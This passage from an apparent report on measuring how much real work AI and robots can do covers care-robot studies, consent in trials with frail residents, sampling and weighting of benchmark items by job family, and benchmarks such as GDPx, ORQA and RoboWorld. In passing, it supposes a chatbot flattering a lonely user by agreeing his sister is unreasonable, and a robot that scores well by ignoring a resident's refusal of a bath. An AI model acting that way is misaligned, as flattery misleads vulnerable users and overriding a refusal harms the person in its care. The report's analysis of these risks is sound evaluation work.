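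Tests related to childcare have similar limits. In *PediaMind-R1* (2026), three experts rated advice on 100 situations involving babies with different temperaments. Special training raised a model's average score for caregiving suitability from 0.75 to 0.88 out of 1, but no parent tried the advice on a baby. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scores answers to children aged 7 to 11 on criteria such as whether the language suits their age and whether they are encouraged to seek help responsibly. These checks are reasonable before children use a model, but they don't show what a child understood or did next.

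Researchers who test emotional support more often ask the people who received it to rate it. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of verbal harassment, participants felt better able to cope after reading a language model's replies (average rating 5.45) than after reading an expert's (3.83). But they gave these ratings immediately after reading the replies, so the ratings don't measure whether the effect lasted.

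The models' advantage in such comparisons may partly come from writing more. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the chatbot averaged 57 words per turn and the human listeners 15. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, so a trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot could give a different result from a study of people who already like using one.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites an analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for less than eight weeks, so a lasting benefit is still possible. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial among university students, found that the Flourish app improved positive emotions and sense of belonging. The analysis included students who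 barely used the app, which makes the result more credible, but isolated older people may respond differently.

Simulated users offer a cheaper way to test longer conversations. *EmoHarbor* (2026) used them and found that models converse well but are weak at adapting their support to the individual. Real people's preferences are also an incomplete guide, because exchanges that seem helpful can carry subtle risks, as *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns. A lonely man might prefer a chatbot that agrees his sister is unreasonable, although a good friend would suggest calling her.

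### What care workers think of robots

Care workers can see problems that a laboratory test misses. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people with healthcare experience. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Mexico or Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or helped people walk.

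Participants rated the robot that helped patients into bed 0.30 points lower than the delivery robot for expected usefulness, on a seven-point scale, and 0.18 points lower for ethics. These differences were small, and the ratings for all four robots were mostly positive. One participant explained that staff would have to watch the lifting robot throughout, so it might save little time.

The walking robot, an exoskeleton that patients wear, got the highest ethical rating, so physical contact alone doesn't explain the lower ratings. Several participants said it could give patients more independence, which may explain why they preferred it to a machine that moves the patient for them.

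The survey is weak evidence about how these robots would work in practice, because participants judged them from short videos. It also didn't include patients, who might prefer a robot to a stranger for some intimate tasks. Developers could still use the results to decide what to investigate first, such as how much supervision a lifting robot needs.

### The objection that care isn't a set of tasks

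Some philosophers and social scientists would reject the list of bathing skills at the start of this section. They argue that care is a relationship, and that dividing it into tasks leaves out what makes it care. The idea comes from the ethics of care, a tradition that began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan. She criticised moral theories based on abstract rules and emphasised people's responsibilities to one another.

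The political theorist Joan Tronto developed the idea further in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), where she describes care as a process that includes noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and seeing how the person responds. A robot that washes an arm perfectly does only part of the third step. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe applies this tradition to robots. As Londoño and colleagues summarise her view, designers should consider how a robot changes the relationships and responsibilities around a patient, as well as how effectively it works.

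Suppose a care home buys one machine for washing and another for conversation, and both pass their tests. A resident who used to tell an aide about her pain during her bath now has nobody to tell. Both tasks still get done, but her care is worse, and neither test would detect the change.

This is a strong objection to adding up task scores and calling the total "care", but a much weaker one to testing individual tasks, because a partial test can show that a system is harmful or unfit. A robot that presses too hard on a resident's abdomen shouldn't bathe her, whatever her relationship with the staff. He and colleagues propose using their benchmark to screen robots before anyone uses them in care, where a pass would mean only that a robot is ready for the next test.

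Defenders of the relational view could reply that tests also influence what developers build. If the only published scores are for force and speed, developers will improve those and neglect the rest. Care homes could reduce this risk by also measuring effects on relationships, such as how much time staff spend with each resident and whether residents still tell staff about problems.

### Consent and safety when frail people are the test subjects

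Tests with healthy volunteers are safer but can't show how a robot affects frail people. Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31 who sat upright on a stool, and ethics restrictions ruled out recording the chest and pelvis. The team then tried its robot on a mannequin. These precautions were sensible, but the recordings don't show how to wash someone who is in pain, has fragile skin or can't sit up.

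Existing safety standards aren't enough for testing robots in care work. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* that industrial robot standards assume healthy working adults who have learned about the risks. A resident with dementia may not understand that a robot is about to move, or may not be able to get out of its way.

Simulated patients can help in early testing. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes a language model that plays a person with dementia during daily care. Fourteen experts rated 112 of the model's replies and found that it often lost track of the activity or the care setting. Testers could use such a simulator to find out whether an assistant gives confusing instructions, but not to establish that it would be safe with real patients.

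Tests of care work eventually have to include frail people. A 2004 US trial shows that this can work for bathing by human staff. *Continuing education interventions about person-centered care targeted for nurses* reports that in this trial, Sloane and colleagues compared two gentler ways of bathing 73 nursing home residents with dementia. They filmed the baths and measured discomfort, agitation and skin condition. A robot trial could use the same measures, but a carer would also need to stay beside the resident, ready to stop the machine. If the carer caught a resident who was slipping, the testers should record a near miss even though nobody was hurt.

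By the same rule as for fall alarms, testers would need about 3,000 baths without a serious injury to show that such injuries occur in fewer than one bath in 1,000. With 20 residents bathing twice a week, that would take 75 weeks. Testers could recruit more homes, but they would first need good evidence from manikins and healthy volunteers to justify exposing so many people to the risk.

Consent also has to continue throughout the trial. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend explanations in plain language, repeated checks and procedures suited to people who may be unable to decide for themselves. A relative might legally agree on a resident's behalf, but the resident can still push the robot away. Excluding people who can't give formal consent would avoid this problem, but the results wouldn't apply to many people who need help with bathing.

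Testers should decide in advance how to score a trial in which the person refuses care. *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) examines how a widely used training video for nurses presents resistance to bathing and the proper response to it. In a robot trial, if only completed baths count as successes, a robot that ignores a refusal will score higher than one that stops. A better rule would count stopping as the correct response and record separately that the person still needs a wash, so that a carer can ask again later.

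## Assembling an evaluation that represents the economy

An evaluator with good tests of bathing, plumbing and contract drafting still has to decide how many of each to include. That depends on what the evaluation is for, and some benchmark developers think representing the economy is the wrong aim.

### The case against a representative test

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a benchmark for AI agents in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and software engineering. The firm deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable AI earns a high return. If they are right, an item about an insurance clerk's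 work replaces one that would be more informative to developers and investors.

A representative test would include many ordinary tasks that every leading model passes. Those tasks wouldn't help rank the models, which is a good argument for a test that tracks the limits of AI. GDPx avoids the ranking problem by being very hard, with a top score of 12%.

The argument doesn't apply to estimating how much work AI can do. A system could score 12% on exceptionally hard tasks and already be able to do most of an insurance clerk's job. The case for GDPx also depends on a forecast that the benchmark can't test, because the scores would be the same even if most AI revenue came from insurance claims or robot cleaners.

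GDPx can't compare models reliably in every field it covers. Nearly every model scores zero in finance and law, so it can't yet rank them in those fields. Safety filters lower some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three fields.

An AI developer could reasonably choose GDPx, while a labour ministry needs a representative sample. An organisation that needs both should publish two scores, because their average would be useful for neither purpose.

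### Dividing 1,000 items among 22 job families

Suppose a US labour ministry commissions 1,000 items to cover the 22 civilian job families. A strictly proportional division would give farming three items and law eight, which is too few to learn much about either. The ministry could instead give every family at least 20 items, which uses 440, and divide the other 560 by each family's share of work:

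items = 20 + 560 × share of work.

The table uses the shares of employees and of the wage bill from May 2025.

| Job family | Items, by employment | Items, by wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 60 | 103 |
| Business and financial operations | 58 | 72 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 55 | 75 |
| Educational instruction and library | 53 | 52 |
| Construction and extraction | 43 | 42 |
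| Computer and mathematical | 39 | 52 |
| Architecture and engineering | 30 | 35 |
| Life, physical and social science | 25 | 27 |
| The other 14 families together | 637 | 542 |

Dividing the items by employment gives 446 to the ten families that do mostly manual, protective or care work. In the collection that Wang and colleagues studied, benchmarks of physical tasks supplied only 3% of the sample. Dividing by wage bill instead moves about 95 items to the eight families named in the table, and nearly half of those items go to management. Construction's count hardly changes, because its average pay ($65,360, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics) is close to the average for all employees.

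Dividing by hours makes a fairly small difference. People in management, business and finance worked an average of 41.2 hours a week in 2025, compared with 38.3 for everyone at work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). This raises the two families' combined total from 118 items to 124. Transport workers averaged 38.7 hours, according to the BLS's *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked*, so their total rises from 69 to 70. The effect is larger where part-time work is common. A family that averaged 30 hours would lose about a fifth of its items above the minimum.

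The choice of survey can matter more than the choice between counting workers and counting hours. In the household survey, which includes the self-employed and is the source of the figures on hours, 19% of workers are in management, business and finance, compared with 14% in the employer survey. Using the household headcount would give these occupational families 147 items, and using hours would give them 155.

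Unpaid work needs its own set of test items, with weights from time-use surveys. Adding it to a sample weighted by pay would require putting a price on an hour of caring for one's own father, and any price would be disputable. Paid and unpaid work could be combined in a sample weighted by hours, but a separate score for unpaid work would still be more useful because employers and families make different decisions.

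### Choosing the tasks within each family

Even with the right number of items for each family, all 49 items for healthcare support could be about paperwork. To prevent this, the ministry should divide the items among occupations in proportion to employment, which would give about 27 of them to home health and personal care aides. It should then draw tasks at random, giving a higher chance to tasks that take more of the working day. For aides, it would first need to collect time diaries, because existing estimates of task time are unreliable for care.

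The ministry should draw the tasks before anyone considers how easy they are to test. If "bathing a patient" is drawn and nobody can test it yet, it should stay on the list as untested. Replacing it with "keeping records of the patient's care" would add the kind of task that benchmarks already overrepresent.

If a system passes half of a family's 20 items, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Twenty items are enough to distinguish a system that nearly always fails from one that usually succeeds, but not to show that one system is ten points better than another, so ranking systems within a small family would require more items.

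### Recovering an economy-wide estimate

The minimum of 20 items per family gives small families more than their share. Law, for example, has 2.4% of the items but only 0.8% of employees. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each family's success rate by its share of work and summing the results.

Suppose a system passes 60% of the items in each of the eight families named in the table and 30% in each of the other 14. The eight account for 36.3% of employees, so weighting by headcount gives an estimate of 0.363 × 60% + 0.637 × 30%, or 41% of work. They account for 53.2% of the wage bill, so weighting by pay gives 46%. A labour ministry and a finance ministry could use the same test results with different weights.

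The minimum reduces precision only slightly. If the system passes about half the items in every family, the economy-wide estimate has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,000 tasks. Both figures assume that the items are drawn at random from the work.

Reweighting works badly when a family has few items. Food service has 8.8% of employees, so if the test had only one food-service item, passing or failing it would move the estimate by 8.8 points. Another country could have the same problem if it reweighted the American items to match its own workforce. If a third of its workers farmed, the 22 farming items in this design would by themselves give the national estimate a margin of error of about seven points.

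Reweighting cannot correct for a job family that has no test items. If the test leaves out food service and the system can do 50% of the work in the other 21 families, the true total is between 46% and 54%. If the test leaves out all ten manual, protective and care families and the system can do 50% of the work in the rest, the range is 28% to 72%. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 100% would give 50% in both cases and hide how much is untested.

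### How many tasks are testable

Keeping untestable tasks on the list would leave many blanks. In *Self-building benchmarks*, Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) started with 2,058 core O*NET tasks in business and finance, computing, and management. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what materials and tools a practical exam for each task would need, then kept only the 149 tasks (7.2%) that could be tested remotely using text and data, without any software.

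Computing had the lowest share of testable tasks, at 3.9%, against 9.8% in business and finance. This reverses the usual pattern in benchmarks and shows how much the share depends on what the system can use during the test. About 68% of the tasks needed either no tools or some combination of function calls, a computer and a web browser, all of which current agents can use. Some of those tasks would still be untestable for other reasons, such as needing a virtual laboratory, but a repeat of the study today should find far more than 7.2% testable. None of the three families does much manual or care work, where the share would be lower.

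The language models also wrote and marked the exams, which made them cheap to produce but unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 83% of the 149 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 did so for 16%. Only 13 tasks had a valid exam from all three exam-writing models. On those 13, Claude averaged 72 out of 100 on the exams written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26 on those written by o3. This 46-point difference on the same tasks means that the score depends as much on the exam as on the system. Before relying on exams like these, an evaluator should have people who do the job check them.

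### Testing occupational knowledge

Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) also used automation in *ORQA*, but based each question on an official or professional source, such as a regulator or a licensing board. The benchmark has 480 multiple-choice questions covering 116 occupations in 21 job families, with the questions divided among the families by wage bill. One question asks about the safe limit for anaesthetic gas during surgery on a large animal, and the answer comes from US workplace safety guidance.

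Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 15 models, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. Leading models scored about 78% to 80% on questions for healthcare practitioners, 44% to 46% in installation and repair, and 36% to 43% in office work. GPT-5.4 got every question for sheet metal workers wrong, but there were only about four questions per occupation, so this is weak evidence about how well it handles questions about the trade in general.

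ORQA is one of the few benchmarks to include manual occupations in roughly the right proportions, but it tests only what people in them are supposed to know. A model that correctly answers questions about the rules for working on a roof may still be unable to repair one. The quality checks also need improvement, since human reviewers and the automatic filter agreed only about 67% of the time on which questions were good.

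Weighting the occupations by wage bill barely changed the ranking of the models, which also closely matched the GDPval ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. This gives SemiAnalysis some support, because it suggests that a buyer who only wants the best general model may not need a representative sample. But weights matter for the score itself, because scores on healthcare and office questions differed by about 40 points. A version with only healthcare questions could rank the models in the same order and still greatly overstate what they know about other work.

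### Choosing physical tasks by their value

The most ambitious attempt to represent physical work is RoboWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks from October 2026. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, describe how they chose what to simulate. They divided each occupation's wage bill among its O*NET tasks according to importance and frequency. A language model then estimated how much of each task is physical and broke that part into small actions, such as threading a bolt or pouring a liquid. The weight of an action is the sum, over all tasks, of

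value of the task × physical share of the task × the action's share of the physical part.

Suppose pump maintenance is worth $10 billion a year, 60% of it is physical, and tightening bolts is 10% of the physical part. Pump maintenance then adds $600 million to the weight of tightening bolts. Dividing the tightening into smaller actions would divide the $600 million among them, so the total doesn't depend on how finely the model splits the work.

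Many occupations share the same actions. One group, "tighten", combines 529 actions, including driving screws and threading spark plugs. The team also listed what each group requires of a robot, such as limiting its torque, and of the simulator, such as realistic friction. An action counts as covered only if the chosen simulations supply everything it requires.

Aggarwal and Welleck selected 120 simulations in tiers:

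| Aim of the tier | Simulations |
|---|---|
| The most valuable physical work in the economy | 20 |
| Healthcare, education, protective services and transport | 20 |
| Engineering, computing and science | 20 |
| All 22 job families in turn | 23 |
| Niche occupations | 9 |
| Neglected capabilities, such as handling fluids and cloth | 8 |
| Everyday activities | 20 |

The last tier uses the American Time Use Survey, so it includes unpaid cooking, cleaning and care, which most workplace benchmarks leave out. The team kept hours of everyday life separate from the value of paid work because combining them would have required an arbitrary exchange rate. Like the minimum of 20 items, the later tiers stop the largest occupations from taking every place.

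The team has built 25 of the 120 tasks so far. It tested three general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled simulated robots for up to three hours per task. None completed any of the 25 tasks, and Opus 5.5 earned no partial credit on 16 of them. On an easier set of 25 tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded at 32%, Astra at 24% and Terra at 12%.

The team selected simulations by economic value, but the agents that wrote the tasks within them also aimed for particular success rates. They included some tasks that models would always fail, because a range of difficulty is useful for training. Scores on these tasks can show improvement over time, but they can't be used to estimate a share of the economy, so the results don't show that AI can do 0% of physical work. The test also used general models rather than specialised robot systems. When the team trained the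 robot model π0.5 on two tasks with a gift box, its success rate rose from 0% to 53%.

The selection method is more useful than the current scores for building a representative evaluation. A ministry could reuse the weights and draw ordinary tasks at random. However, the method breaks only the physical part of each task into actions, so the sample would include lifting a client's arm but not asking permission. The ministry would have to add the social side of care separately.

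### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses indicators that describe AI in nine domains. These range from language, social interaction and creativity to vision, handling objects and robotics, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. Each domain has a scale from level 1, for problems that AI has solved, to level 5, for performance that matches all aspects of the human ability. In its 2025 report, the OECD placed AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales.

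Nine abilities are far easier to track than almost 19,000 tasks, and they include ones that benchmarks neglect. But the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so experts rely on their own judgment there. The ratings also date from November 2024, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The OECD plans to start developing tests for the missing levels in 2027.

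*The OECD AI exposure measure* calculates the gap between the indicators and what each occupation requires. Office and administrative support is the closest match, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. In ORQA, by contrast, leading models did worse on office questions than on healthcare ones. Both results can be right, because a system may have the general abilities for office work and still not know a particular filing rule. This is a good reason not to substitute ability ratings for tests of the work.

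The OECD has also collected tasks from practical exams for workers. Staneva describes these tasks, which come from final exams in German vocational training and from US licensing exams, and include giving a manicure and designing a lid for a container. No AI system took these exams. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that in July 2022 a group of 12 computer scientists rated how confident they were that AI could do 13 of the tasks.

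The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the task. One expert averaged 30% across all the tasks and another 73%, so the result depended heavily on who was asked. Some experts had to guess what a task involved. One task was to create a three-dimensional computer model, but the description didn't specify whether the object was a cup or a car. The ratings are too old to use, but the exams could supply items for manual and care work.

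### Choosing tasks that workers want to delegate

A representative sample shows how much work AI can do, but not whether anybody wants AI to do it. *JobBench* starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations that had an average rating above 3 out of 5 and high total wages. Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against source material, so in one task the system must compare several years of water quality data before publication.

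This is a sensible way to choose what to build. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9%, the best result among the 36 combinations of model and software tested, which leaves plenty of room for improvement on work that people would gladly hand over. But the score doesn't measure what share of such work AI can do, because the developers also required every duty to be suitable for a computer. That rule would exclude lifting clients, for example, though aides may well want help with it.

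Workers' preferences also don't fully show what should be automated in care. An aide might gladly delegate bathing a difficult client, but the client might dread being washed by a machine. For care tasks, a survey like this should ask both workers and clients. Their answers work best as labels on the items in a representative sample, so that readers can see separate results for work that people do and don't want to delegate.

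### Reporting what a score supports

Hua and colleagues propose that every benchmark of knowledge work come with a one-page record of the activity it represents, the setting of the test, the work product the task requires, and the part of that product the score evaluates. The same record works for care tasks with small changes. The example below is a record for an invented test of a robot that helps people out of bed.

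| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Moving a client from a bed to a wheelchair |
| Tested setting | A laboratory bedroom with a healthy volunteer and an aide standing by |
| Required result | The client is seated safely, and the robot asked before touching them |
| Evaluated result | Whether the client is seated, and the peak force on the body |

The instructions require the robot to ask first, but the score doesn't depend on whether it did. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap. The developer should either add the check or make a narrower claim. The test also doesn't measure whether the client stays mobile over the next year, but the developer never claimed it did, so this is a limit of the test's scope rather than a flaw.

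Some evaluation gaps take little work to close. In the software task where a system could upload the wrong list of users, one added check caught all three faulty scripts that had passed the original six tests. GDPval has a gap in a task about assessing the risks of grant applicants. The requested tool must work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide doesn't include a check for this.

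Hua and colleagues also offer a list of 18 activities for labelling benchmarks. They built it from occupations that require at least a medium amount of training, so it isn't suitable for much manual and care work. O*NET's 41 activities would suit an evaluation of the whole economy better.

At most, the robot test supports a claim like "In a laboratory, the robot moved healthy volunteers into a wheelchair in 18 of 20 attempts without exceeding the force limit." It doesn't show that the robot can do 90% of transfers in home care, where the setting and the people are different.

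A report on many tasks also needs to include how much of the work they cover. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* groups occupations by the share of their relevant activities that its benchmark includes. The score for financial analyst work is 0.84 on 317 items, which cover seven of 14 activities. If the 14 activities took equal time and the score were a success rate, the system could do anywhere from 42% to 92% of the job, depending on how well it did the seven untested activities.

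For the 1,000-item evaluation, the headline should therefore include four figures: the share of working hours that the tested items represent, the success rate on them, the share of hours left untested, and the resulting range of possible success rates for all work. The report should give the same figures for each job family and state which country the weights come from.

### Estimating the cost of full coverage

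Benchmark developers publish little about what their items cost. *JobBench* reports that the cost of grading a full run fell from $38–46 to about $1.50–2 when the team switched to a cheaper AI judge, which gave almost the same scores. Writing realistic tasks and staging physical ones must cost far more than grading, but any estimate of the amounts is a guess.

The estimate below assumes that a non-physical item takes ten hours of expert time at $60 an hour to write and check, and an hour to grade. It assumes that a physical item costs $5,000 to design and stage, and needs 20 attempts of 20 minutes each. Physical items make up 46% of the total, matching Anthropic's estimate of physical work's share of US working hours.

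| | 1,000-item sample | Five items for each O*NET task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1,000 | 93,980 |
| Writing non-physical items | $0.3 million | $30 million |
| Staging physical items | $2.3 million | $216 million |
| Testing one system | $0.2 million | $20 million |

Full coverage would cost about $250 million before any testing began. The total depends mostly on the cost of staging each physical item. At $1,000 per item it would be about $74 million, and at $20,000 about $900 million. These figures exclude the robots and the long safety trials that care work requires.

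Few people need to test every task. A random sample of 1,000 tasks can estimate the share of work that AI can do, to within a few percentage points, for about a hundredth of the cost. Testing every task is useful only to someone who needs a result for each one, and even then, five items per task would give very rough results.

The sample could be cheaper still. A standard rule in survey design is to sample each group in proportion to its share of the work divided by the square root of its cost per item. Here a physical item costs about eight times as much as a non-physical one, so the rule gives physical work about a third as many items per working hour. About 1,000 non-physical and 300 physical items would estimate the total as precisely as the original design, for $2.3 million instead of $2.8 million, including one test. But the results for manual and care work would be less precise, so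 a ministry that cares about those families in particular should keep the original division.

Simulation could reduce staging costs, since coding agents built all of RoboWorld's simulations. But an agent assigned to break them found a defect in about three-quarters of them, such as a football that shot away without the robot touching it. Evaluators would also have to compare a sample of the simulated results with real trials.

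### What to build first

A ministry that can't pay for everything at once should begin where a new item would fill the largest gap for the least money:

1. **Clerical work.** Office and administrative support has 11.4% of employees, and many of its workers would struggle to find other jobs. Most of the tasks need only a computer, but the test should include phone calls, visitors and missing forms as well as documents.
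2. **Work with other people.** Teaching, selling, managing and social work all depend on conversation, which benchmarks mostly leave out. Trained actors could play pupils, customers and clients, as they already play patients in medical exams.
3. **Food service, cleaning and transport.** These families have about a fifth of employees. Many of their tasks repeat often and take place in kitchens, hotel rooms and warehouses that testers can copy.
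4. **Construction and repair.** Vocational exams provide ready-made tasks, but each attempt uses up materials and takes a skilled examiner's time.

Home care is hard to place in this order because it is the largest occupation and among the most expensive to test. Trials with frail people also need long preparation. The ministry should therefore start the early stages of home care testing alongside the clerical items, even though the results will probably arrive last.
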